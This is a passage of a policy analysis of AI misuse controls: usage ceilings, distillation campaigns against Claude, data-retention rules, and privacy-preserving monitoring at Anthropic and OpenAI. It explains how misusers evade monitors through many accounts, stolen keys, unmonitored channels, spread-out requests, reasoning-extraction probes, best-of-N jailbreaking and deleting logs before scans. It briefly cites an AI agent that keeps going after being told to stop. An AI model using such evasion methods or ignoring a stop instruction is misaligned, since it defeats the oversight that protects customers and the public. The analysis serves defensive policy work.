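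Anthropic's handling of Fable 5 in July 2026 shows why the purpose of a cap needs checking. When the model returned on 1 July, after the export controls ended, subscribers on several plans could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it. Anthropic announced this cap in a paragraph on availability, gave no safety reason for it, and said it would last only until 7 July, after which subscribers would need usage credits to use Fable. The cap was probably a matter of capacity or price, because letting people pay for more use would defeat a ceiling meant to contain a dangerous model.

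### Which harms need volume

A ceiling can only prevent harms that take many requests, such as mass fraud. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised their users as human. Over two weeks in April, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, who sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 real people.

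That is a huge number of messages for a fraud, but it comes to only about 117 a minute. If each message took one request, the operation would use about 3% of the 4,000 requests a minute that Anthropic's lowest standard tier now allows one organisation. The spending cap might have slowed the studio if it had not used many throwaway organisations. A per-minute ceiling low enough to stop the studio would also have stopped many ordinary businesses.

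Searching widely for security flaws also means checking many targets, but ordinary software may be able to do the checking instead of the model. One criminal in the same report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used an existing scanning tool to search them for passwords and keys. Once a scanner works, its owner can run it on millions of targets without using the model, so a ceiling on requests has little effect. A ceiling matters more if the model has to examine each target itself. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting log-in data for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

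Sending many requests also helps people find a way past a safeguard. Anthropic describes an AI laboratory that sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's private reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Suppose each attempt independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of working. Someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of at least one success, while someone who makes 12,000 is almost certain to succeed. A separate ceiling on blocked requests could stop this search earlier without restricting most users. However, security researchers would reach it before other honest users because their legitimate work often triggers blocks.

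A ceiling on use doesn't prevent a harm that needs only one dangerous answer, and it may do little to stop a targeted break-in. Anthropic reports that one attacker went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours, and might never have reached a weekly limit.

### Ceilings, detection and the price of an account

For harms that do need volume, a misuser can get around a ceiling by using more accounts. How many accounts she needs depends on how much she can do with each one before the developer closes it:

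**Accounts needed = requests the task takes ÷ (hourly ceiling × hours to detection)**

In a hypothetical example, a developer limits each account to 100 requests an hour and takes 24 hours to detect misuse. Each account can send 2,400 requests before the developer detects the misuse. A task of 60,000 requests therefore needs 25 accounts, which cost $1,250 at $50 each.

| Change | Requests per account | Accounts needed | Cost |
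|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 25 | $1,250 |
| Ceiling of 10 requests an hour | 240 | 250 | $12,500 |
| Detection in 2.4 hours | 240 | 250 | $12,500 |
| Both | 24 | 2,500 | $125,000 |
| New accounts cost $500 each | 2,400 | 25 | $12,500 |

Cutting the usage ceiling to a tenth hinders a misuser as much as detecting misuse ten times faster, because the most a misuser can do with an account before being caught is the ceiling multiplied by the detection time. But a lower ceiling slows every heavy user, while faster detection affects only the people it flags, some of them wrongly. Identity checks, which make new accounts more expensive, burden honest customers once rather than every hour. A developer that can speed up detection should usually do that before lowering the ceiling.

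The example assumes that a lower ceiling does not change how long detection takes, but a misuser who sends 10 requests an hour may be harder to notice than one who sends 100. If detection then takes 240 hours, she can again send 2,400 requests from each account, and the lower ceiling only delays the misuse. For some harms a delay is valuable, for instance if it gives defenders time to install a patch.

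A stolen key changes the calculation because the thief does not pay for an account. Anthropic found that attackers had used one stolen key for roughly three weeks. At 100 requests an hour, that is long enough to make about 50,000 requests, which would cover most of the task in the example.

### The distillation campaigns

Distillation depends on volume more than almost any other misuse, because the new model learns from a large number of examples. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of running campaigns to copy Claude, with over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

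Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, technical details attached to requests, and in some cases reports from other firms that had seen the same users. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

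Bans did not stop the campaigns, because the companies bought access from resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced those that Anthropic closed. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. In September Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Alibaba's was the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. After Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another group.

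The averages per account are surprisingly low:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, disclosed in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 in total |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 in a day |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 270 in 20 days |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 in ten days |

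Even on its busiest day, Alibaba averaged about 36 exchanges an hour per account, well below the ceiling of 100 in the invented example. Some accounts were surely much busier than average. Still, a ceiling low enough to restrict these campaigns would also interrupt a programmer whose coding agent sends dozens of requests for one task.

Anthropic has instead tried to make each request less useful to a distiller. Distillers particularly want the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers. Claude now summarises this reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also introduced "preserved thinking", which stops new API customers from altering earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning. According to Help Net Security, the company had extended this protection to all API accounts by November.

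Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated in October that its new methods had reduced the data that distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. Under the formula, a 90% reduction has the same effect as making the ceiling one-tenth as high. If only a tenth of requests yield usable data, a distiller who needs 60,000 usable answers must send 600,000 requests, which takes 250 accounts. The methods have little effect on an honest customer who only wants the answer.

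Anthropic also made detection faster and repeated attempts more expensive. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. In the example, detection in two hours would raise the number of accounts needed from 25 to 300. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic also caps persistent abusers' usage and bills them for blocked requests. These caps are clearly safety ceilings, since Anthropic applies them in response to what a customer has done.

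The reported reduction is less reassuring given the size of the campaigns. A 90% cut to a campaign as large as Alibaba's would leave the equivalent of about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as the three February campaigns combined, and a 99% cut would leave 1.5 million. The comparison is rough because the reduction refers to reasoning tokens, not exchanges, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. But Anthropic says its own research achieved significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, so the remainder could still be useful for distillation.

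Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and cites their campaigns as a reason to restrict chip exports to China. Clubic notes that the October result is based on internal evaluations and that Anthropic does not know how long the defences will last. Other developers describe the same problem but give fewer figures. According to NDTV, OpenAI said in November that it was seeing more attempts at misuse, including by groups trying to distil its models.

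Stronger safeguards may also send distillers elsewhere. Anthropic says Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil the restricted Mythos models, which suggests that limiting who can use a model helps. This evidence is not conclusive, because there were also far fewer Mythos accounts to buy or steal.

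### The cost to heavy users

Ceilings most affect customers whose legitimate use is as heavy as misuse would be, such as a company that has an agent check millions of lines of its own code. Ramp limits, which restrict how quickly use can grow, also hinder customers whose needs rise suddenly. OpenAI recommends that customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about an hour and a half, which may be longer than a security team wants to wait when it has just discovered a break-in and needs to search its logs.

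Measures against distillation also burden legitimate customers. Anthropic says its classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, but a customer that sends a million could still have up to 1,000 wrongly blocked. According to Clubic, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, including legitimate ones, since 24 September. Some developers have also had to change their software to fit the new rules on editing conversations. Refunding customers who successfully challenge a block would remove much of the unfairness while keeping the charge for distillers.

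Adding computers helps when capacity is the problem. Anthropic, for example, has announced higher usage limits alongside a computing deal with SpaceX. Customers that can wait can send work in batches, which Anthropic exempts from ramp limits. OpenAI sells reserved capacity to large customers that need predictable access.

Where safety is the concern, a developer can give higher ceilings to customers whose identity it has verified. This need not make misuse cheaper. For example, a verified organisation might get 1,000 requests an hour, ten times the ordinary ceiling, while a convincing fake organisation costs $5,000 to set up. If detection still takes 24 hours, someone misusing the model would need three fake organisations to make the 60,000 requests and would pay $15,000, compared with $1,250 for ordinary accounts.

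The published tiers instead depend on purchases, usage history and account standing. Verification would also make each customer's keys more valuable to thieves. The customer can limit the damage by setting a low ceiling on each project, so that a thief who steals one project's key cannot use up the whole organisation's allowance. Anthropic requires organisations in its cyber programme to replace keys at least every seven days. That rule would also have shortened the three weeks for which attackers used the stolen key, unless they could steal its replacement too.

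## Deciding which channels must be monitored

A developer can detect a stolen API key or a network of fake accounts only if someone examines the traffic, and who can examine it depends on the channel. Anthropic receives every message sent to Claude through its own app, but when someone runs downloaded weights at home, the messages stay on that person's computer.

| Channel | Who sees the traffic | Who can cut off a user | How long records last |
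|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The developer | The developer | As long as the developer's consumer terms allow |
| API | The developer | The developer cuts off the customer, and the customer cuts off its own users | Often 30 days, or not at all for some approved customers |
| Cloud reseller | The reseller, and the developer if the model requires data sharing | The reseller, sometimes at the developer's request | Depends on the model and the customer's settings |
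| Product built by a third party | The product's maker sees each user, and the developer sees the maker's combined requests | The maker, though the developer can cut off the whole product | As long as the maker chooses, plus the developer's own period |
| Government or isolated installation | The operator | The operator | As long as the operator's rules require |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody else | As long as that person chooses, if at all |

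An isolated installation runs on machines with no connection to the developer, as a government body might want for secret work.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse logs of API traffic, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Customers can apply for zero data retention (ZDR), under which OpenAI does not store their prompts and answers after serving the request. OpenAI does not offer ZDR on its consumer ChatGPT plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

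Third-party products are hard to monitor because thousands of users may appear to the developer as one customer. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for their users' compliance with its policies, so oversight of those users depends heavily on the customer.

A developer can also overlook a channel. Outside contractors use Anthropic's models and give feedback on them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's admission that an earlier risk assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A few contractors had also exploited a flaw on those platforms to get an API key, which gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. This may be the same episode as the Discord group's access.

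### Degrees of monitoring

Monitoring can mean very different amounts of scrutiny:

- In a single-request check, a classifier scores one request and its answer, and the system then discards the text.
- In cross-session analysis, the system keeps the text for a while, so that software can compare requests from different conversations and accounts.
- In human review, a person reads the conversations that software has flagged.

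OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave Axios an example of what a single-request check can miss. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. An invented version might run over two weeks:

| Day | Request | Ordinary reason to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which versions of this file-transfer program have a known flaw? | Planning updates |
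| 5 | How do I make a remote-access tool restart after a reboot? | Supporting staff who work from home |
| 9 | Which events does this security product record? | Choosing a product |
| 14 | Write a script that compresses large folders and uploads them at night. | Making backups |

A classifier that blocked any one of these requests would block many technicians. Together, the four could also be a plan to break into a company, stay there, avoid notice and take its files. If 2% of accounts make each kind of request in a given month, and the four are independent, fewer than one account in a million would make all four, so the combination would stand out.

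Real requests are not independent, because a network administrator might well make all four within two weeks. Cross-session analysis would flag her along with the intruder. A human reviewer could then check whether the file-transfer program belongs to her employer, which is a good reason to add human review.

A developer can detect some patterns without keeping any text. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. A developer could discard the prompts, keep only the classifier's scores and still notice an account with 300 blocked requests in an hour. Keeping only the scores would miss the four-step sequence, because every request in it scores as harmless.

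Stolen keys are a similar problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that a thief's requests can look ordinary one at a time. A change from the customer's usual behaviour reveals the theft, but software can only notice that change if it has a record of the customer's earlier behaviour.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it began requiring 30 days of retention for every prompt and answer on its "Mythos-class" models, the tier that includes both. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out the terms. Organisations with zero retention had to switch retention on before they could use the new models, but could keep zero retention on older ones. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that the rule overrode zero-retention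 agreements customers had already negotiated. The rule changed nothing for consumer plans, where Anthropic already stored conversations.

Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Under its general policy, Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. By default, no employee can read the conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as after an automated flag. The system records each access in a log the reviewers cannot alter.

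The rule applies to a covered model on every platform that offers it, including Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. This makes sense because an attacker could otherwise avoid monitoring by buying the same model from a reseller. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models under the rule by 9 November: the Fable and Mythos versions of 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

Anthropic gave two main reasons in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The first is that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction and discarding it immediately is not enough. The second is that some misuse involved stolen customer credentials. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on rud.is, adds that intruders used stolen accounts and keys to attack the customer's own systems,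 data or staff, and that Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests.

This is good evidence that retention catches some attacks, but Anthropic's word "several" doesn't show how many it misses or why the period is 30 days. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic argued for storage over "a meaningful period of time" without claiming that detection needs exactly 30 days. Thirty days would cover the roughly three weeks for which attackers used one stolen key. But if an intruder waits five weeks between steps, no two steps are in storage at once unless software flagged the earlier one.

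### The objections of regulated customers

Many businesses bought Claude through Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) marketplace for AI models, because AWS kept their data away from the model's maker. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only if they shared data with Anthropic. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher writing for Securosis, argued that this removed the reason to use Bedrock. He also complained that AWS gave security teams no warning, and that anyone in a company with the right key could turn on sharing for the whole account.

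Customers got inconsistent answers about where the data was. AWS said it would leave AWS's security boundary, while Anthropic said it would stay in AWS. Farris suggested that both could be true if the data sits on AWS machines, where Anthropic's software and reviewers read it. A compliance officer would still need written confirmation of that arrangement.

A bank or hospital has to do legal work whenever it adds a company that can read its data, whatever that company intends. It may have to notify customers, amend contracts and check that it has a legal basis for sharing the data. US healthcare providers need a special agreement with any supplier that handles patient records. In a Reddit comment quoted by InfoQ, one Bedrock user said his organisation had such an agreement with AWS and asked whether Anthropic would offer one. A German user called the rule a "deal breaker".

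Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while lawyers reviewed the terms, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. The Free Press Journal noted that Microsoft was selling the model to customers at the same time. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private puzzles, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the puzzles.

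Most of these businesses objected to an outside company doing the reviewing, because professional rules often limit who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports. They did not object to monitoring itself. Many already watch their own staff for misuse, and Anthropic says they generally understood the security reasons for it.

In September, Anthropic partly relaxed its June rule on data retention, which Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described as a retreat under pressure from business customers. The default stayed at 30 days, but eligible organisations may temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal applications until they can move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the monitored data in the customer's cloud storage. The June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers,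 according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

### OpenAI kept zero retention

OpenAI took the opposite position on 19 August, when it said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that eligible API customers could keep zero retention on its most capable models. It conceded that its existing checks for these customers judged each interaction individually, and that some serious risks appear only across several. It planned to address this with Private Safety Processing, automated monitoring that does not show the content to OpenAI's staff. Until that was ready, an attacker who spread misuse across several interactions on a zero-retention account faced weaker monitoring at OpenAI than Anthropic's June rule required.

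The difference between the companies was smaller than it first appears. OpenAI also stores ordinary API customers' data for up to 30 days, and it decides who qualifies for zero retention. Even for customers who qualify, it keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. By November its terms also let it withdraw zero retention on particular models from particular customers, with written notice, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm. It may then keep and read the content that its classifiers flag. OpenAI can therefore avoid storing most zero-retention customers' content, but it has to suspect a customer before it starts keeping that content.

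Anthropic made zero data retention unavailable on its strongest models, then added exceptions. It predicted in its August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. That prediction makes a purely commercial motive less likely, though it does not show that the rule works.

Recorded misuse also does not show how much difference, if any, the 30-day retention rule makes. In the cyberattacks that Anthropic (2026) described from December 2025 to August 2026, the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule does not cover. The company found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, but Fable was available for only about two months of that period and had stricter classifiers.

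### Matching capability to the channel

The less a developer monitors a channel, the more strictly it should choose the channel's users or the stronger its safeguards should be.

A developer can reduce expected harm without monitoring a channel. In the harm formula's invented example, monitoring cut expected harm from $10 million a year to $2 million by closing accounts sooner. On an unmonitored channel, the developer could get the same reduction by vetting users to cut the number of misusers from 100 to 20, or by strengthening safeguards to cut the chance of success from 1% to 0.2%. It could also offer a weaker model on that channel.

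Anthropic's exemption for Fable roughly follows this rule. It is open only to eligible organisations for internal use, the classifiers still check all traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw it in response to misuse. The exemption for Mythos is harder to justify. Until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is available, Anthropic lets eligible members of its Cyber Verification Program keep zero retention on Mythos 5.2 if they already have it. These customers get both looser safeguards and less monitoring, so safety rests mostly on vetting, which does not stop someone who steals an approved member's key.

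Downloaded weights are an extreme case because the developer's choice of which model to publish is almost the only control it has. Under the rule, a developer should publish weights only if the expected harm would be acceptable with no safeguards or monitoring. That rules out a Mythos-class model unless equally capable weights are already available, in which case publishing adds less harm. The developer should also leave a margin for error, since users can make a published model more capable through further training and better tools.

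A government agency that runs a model on an isolated system can restrict it to a few named employees, log everything they do and have a separate office read the logs. If the only test is what the developer can see, this looks as risky as unmonitored use. Monitoring by the operator should therefore count if the people doing it are competent and independent of the users. With those controls and well-protected weights, even a very capable model could pass the test.

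The arrangement would do little about misuse that the agency itself orders. If a contract forbids using the model for mass surveillance, a developer that cannot see the traffic cannot tell whether the agency complies. The developer has to decide before delivery whether it trusts the customer, because afterwards it may only be able to withhold new versions. Although this channel is the most restricted, anyone who stole the weights from the agency could use the model with fewer restrictions than users of any other channel.

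### When misusers change channels

A high share of monitored traffic can give false comfort. Suppose a developer monitors 95% of its traffic and detects 90% of the misuse there, but none elsewhere. If misusers are spread across channels like everyone else, it catches 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5% of them. If half of them use the unmonitored channel, it catches 0.50 × 0.90, or 45%. For 1,000 misusers, the results would be:

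| Situation | Misusers on monitored channels | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread like other users | 950 | 855 | 145 |
| Half on the unmonitored channel | 500 | 450 | 550 |
| Half on the unmonitored channel, with 99% detection on the others | 500 | 495 | 505 |
| Half try to use the unmonitored channel, but vetting turns away 90% of them | 950 | 855 | 145 |

Improving detection from 90% to 99% barely helps, because the improvement applies only to the channels that are already monitored. Vetting customers on the small unmonitored channel restores the original result, if the people turned away go back to the monitored channels. It also inconveniences only the customers behind 5% of the traffic.

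Nobody knows what share of real misusers would move to an unmonitored channel. Zhipu's reported switch to models with weaker safeguards suggests that capable groups look for the easiest route. Getting zero retention takes an application and often a business contract, which should discourage casual misusers. But someone who steals a zero-retention customer's key also gets that customer's privacy settings, so an unmonitored channel needs strong account security as well as careful vetting.

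### The case for privacy

Most people whose conversations a developer stores have done nothing wrong. Their conversations may describe a patient's illness, a client's legal defence or a company's plans for a merger, and the patient or client may not know that an AI company holds this information. AI agents can read through a firm's email, documents and code, so they may expose far more than a person would type into a chat box.

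Any stored record can leak, and a developer may be unable to keep a promise to delete it. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect zero-retention customers because it had never stored their data. Farris raises a related worry about the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets authorities demand data from American companies even if it is stored abroad. A European hospital may find that risk unacceptable even if Anthropic chooses its reviewers carefully.

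Developers also decide what counts as misuse. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that neither company had disclosed its specific criteria for judging something "unsafe". Customers therefore cannot know in advance which conversations an employee might read, and the developer can change its standard later. The article also distinguishes a promise that staff cannot see the data from a promise that the company's software cannot. The most skilled attackers can spread out their requests or switch to downloaded weights, so honest customers may give up privacy mainly to catch less careful criminals.

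The developers have some good replies. Access logs, a short list of reviewers and automatic deletion reduce the chance of abuse, though they don't protect retained data from a court order. Customers who cannot accept retention can keep using older models, but they give up more as the gap between old and new models widens. Catching less careful criminals is worthwhile even if spies escape, because those criminals also do real damage.

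The best reply is that monitoring also protects the customer. If an intruder uses a hospital's own key to steal patient records, the theft may be easier to hide without 30 days of stored traffic. This is a reason for someone to store the traffic, but not necessarily the developer. A hospital with a capable security team could store and review its own logs, while a small firm with nobody to read alerts probably gets more protection from the developer's reviewers.

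Developers can therefore most easily justify retaining data from channels that give almost anyone access to a very capable model. Retention is much harder to justify for a vetted bank that already monitors its own staff and cannot legally show its files to outsiders.

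## Monitoring when the provider may not keep the data

A bank that cannot show its files to outsiders could store its own AI traffic and let the developer's software search it for misuse. OpenAI previewed a system of this kind, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026, and Anthropic announced another, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Both companies want to find patterns that run across many requests without their staff reading the text.

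Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it stores part of it. He adds that zero retention moves the work of investigating to the customer rather than removing it.

### One request at OpenAI

Suppose a programmer at the bank asks a model to look for flaws in the bank's log-in service. OpenAI runs the model on its own machines and applies its existing checks to that exchange alone. It then keeps neither the request nor the answer, and the text stays on infrastructure that the bank controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it would store the text, but the bank would control the encryption keys and OpenAI's staff would have no copy of them.

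Automated systems also examine the exchange together with related ones. If the same account later asks how to avoid the bank's security tools and how to send out large files at night, the software may detect a pattern. OpenAI then receives only the category of suspected activity and its severity, while the bank receives the full alert.

OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the account. The bank can investigate using its own records and can appeal. It may choose to send OpenAI the relevant text to show that the work was legitimate.

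In its August announcement, OpenAI did not say how long the bank has to keep the text, how far back the software looks or where the software runs. The bank needs to know where it runs because the stored text would have to leave the bank again for software on OpenAI's machines to read it.

### The same request at Anthropic

If the programmer uses Claude Fable 5.2 instead, the classifiers check the request as usual. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that the company then sends what it calls Sealed Safety Data to storage that the bank owns. This can be an ordinary account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Anthropic keeps no copy and calls this a form of zero data retention, but the record still exists for 30 days in the bank's storage.

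Metz described the monitoring in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, based on an interview with Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models. The customer holds the encryption keys. The cloud company runs Anthropic's software, which carries out "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, the customer gets an automated alert with details of the transcripts and decides how to respond. Anthropic gets an alert too, but cannot open the data.

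Anthropic did not mention the second alert in its September description, in which flags went directly to the customer. It may have changed the design, or it may have left the alert out of that description.

Customers choose separately whether to store the data themselves, manage the keys, and limit review to software. A customer that wants no Anthropic employee to read its conversations therefore has to select software-only review.

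Under the system, Anthropic also refuses new batches of bulk requests, and its service for hosting agents does not run. On the Fable and Mythos models, a customer that manages its own key also loses structured outputs, which force an answer into a fixed format. Some other features still work, but the arrangement does not cover them. For example, Anthropic keeps a document that a programmer uploads through its file service until someone deletes it or it reaches a set expiry date.

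Storage should cost little. A billion tokens of English text is about 4 gigabytes, so a bank that processed a billion tokens a day and kept them for 30 days would store about 120 gigabytes. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, that would cost $2.40 a month, while a billion input tokens on Fable 5.2 cost $8,000. The staff who answer the alerts will cost far more than the storage.

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
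|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | On the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's in a version under development | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses this |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, when OpenAI stores the text | The customer, if it chooses this |
| How long it stays there | Not stated | 30 days |
| What reads it | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's software, run by the cloud company |
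| What the developer receives | Category and severity | An alert without access to the data |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | An alert with transcript details |
| Who may act | OpenAI can enforce its rules, and the customer can investigate and appeal | The customer decides how to respond. What Anthropic may do is not stated |

### Software that reads what staff cannot

The developer's software has to decrypt encrypted text before searching it. As of early September, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had explained how it would do this without giving its own employees access to the text, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

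Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, names some techniques that could help. He leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, though his talk summary does not mention Private Safety Processing and may not describe how it works. Two of the techniques are confidential computing, which seals off part of a computer's memory, and remote attestation, which proves to someone elsewhere what is running there. Together they could work like this:

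1. A processor sets aside an area of memory that even the machine's administrator cannot read.
2. The detection program loads into that area. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key built into the chip.
3. The customer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a version the customer has approved.
4. If they match, the server releases the decryption key to that program alone. The program reads the text and sends out an alert.

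The fingerprint proves which program is running but not that the program is harmless. A dishonest version could hide pieces of the text in its alerts, so limiting the values an alert can take reduces how much it could leak. If OpenAI used 20 categories and five levels of severity, an alert could take only 100 values and would carry less information than a single typed character.

Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because any change to the program changes its fingerprint. When attackers find a new technique, the developer wants to update its detection that day. A customer that inspects each new version will run the old detection in the meantime, while one that accepts every version automatically must again trust the developer.

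OpenAI is also testing what Metz calls private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while the model is processing them. The checks on individual requests would presumably have to move inside the sealed area too.

### An outsider with a stolen key

Both systems are best suited to cases of stolen credentials, because the customer is the victim and wants to stop the thief. The customer can ask the employee who was issued the key whether she made the requests, which the developer can't easily do. Anthropic lists signs of stolen or leaked credentials among the things its software looks for. OpenAI did not mention stolen credentials in August, though its examples of misuse across accounts and repeated attempts to get past safeguards would cover some thefts.

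Scans can come too late to stop a fast attack. One attacker in Anthropic's misuse report took about three hours to get from a stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems. Anthropic has not published the time between scans, but if it were six hours, an attack of that length would have an even chance of finishing before the next scan began. Somebody also has to read the alerts when they arrive. Help Net Security told security teams at regulated firms that they now had to staff the alert queue, which is harder for a firm with only one security person, who can't watch it around the clock.

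A thief who spreads out his requests may escape detection by the software altogether. The customer's storage holds 30 days of data, but Help Net Security noted that Anthropic has not disclosed how much of it the software examines at once. In the invented break-in from the last section, the harmless-looking requests came on days 1, 5, 9 and 14, so a seven-day window would never contain more than two of them.

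When records are stored with the customer, an attacker who controls the customer's cloud account may also control the storage, the keys and the inbox for alerts, and so could delete the evidence before anyone looks at it. Records on Anthropic's machines would survive this. A careful customer would put the data in a separate account, with different administrators and a setting that prevents early deletion. Anthropic's own alert helps only if a scan takes place before the deletion.

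### A rogue employee

Employers are well placed to judge an employee's requests. A security engineer who asks for exploit code may be testing a system as part of her job, and her manager can check whether she had permission. Under the ordinary 30-day rule, a reviewer at Anthropic would see her request but not whether the test was permitted.

The alert should not go to the person it concerns. In a small security team, the engineer misusing the model could easily be the one who reads the alerts or has permission to delete the logs. Neither company has published rules on who at the customer should receive the alerts. Sending them to two departments, such as security and legal, would be a simple precaution.

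An employee can also leave the monitored system by using a personal account. Anthropic warns that if a programmer signs in to its coding tool this way, the employer's zero-retention arrangement does not cover the session. The employer would probably get no alert either, because the requests would not pass through its organisation. Administrators can force staff to log in through the company, but they have to turn that setting on. Anthropic would still run its ordinary checks on requests from a personal account, and the account would not give access to Mythos unless Anthropic had separately approved the employee.

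An AI agent that exceeds its instructions is a similar case. OpenAI's example is an agent that continues after someone tells it to stop. The customer has strong reason to act on an alert about this, since nobody there wanted the agent to continue.

### A customer that is itself the misuser

Suppose a registered security company passes vetting and then uses the model to break into other people's systems. If alerts went only to that company, as Anthropic's September description implied, no one else would be told of the crime. The company could ignore the alerts. It would also learn which requests had triggered them and could rewrite those requests until the alerts stopped.

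The second alert, to Anthropic, lessens this problem, but an alert without evidence is hard to act on. If ten of 10,000 customers were malicious, software that flagged 90% of the malicious ones and 1% of the rest would flag nine malicious customers and about 100 honest ones. A reviewer who could read the text might separate the two groups in a day. Without the text, Anthropic would have to cut off about 11 honest customers for each malicious one, or ask everyone flagged to explain themselves.

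OpenAI's design has the same problem but a clearer procedure. OpenAI may enforce its rules on the signal alone, and a customer that objects can send the text, so the burden of proof falls on the customer. A dishonest company can select the text it sends. A hospital that followed the rules may have no right to share patient records, which would leave it without a good way to show that it did.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a customer it suspects of misuse. This would work better for ending misuse than for proving it, because the required written notice gives the customer a chance to stop, and OpenAI cannot recover text it never stored.

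Anthropic may have more evidence than Turow's account suggests. Its general retention rules allow it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years "even with ZDR or HIPAA arrangements in place". (HIPAA is the US law on health records.) Anthropic does not say whether this includes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The rules and Turow's account are compatible if the classifiers can flag and save a request as it passes through Anthropic's machines, while the later scans leave the stored data sealed. If so, Anthropic could read the openly dangerous requests but not the harmless-looking ones around them. A bank that wants no outsider to read its data should get a written answer on this.

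The customer owns the storage and holds the keys, so a malicious one might also interfere with the monitoring by deleting records before a scan or refusing to release the key. Anthropic could prevent this by requiring a recent complete scan for access to the model, but it has not said publicly whether it does.

### Misuse spread over several customers

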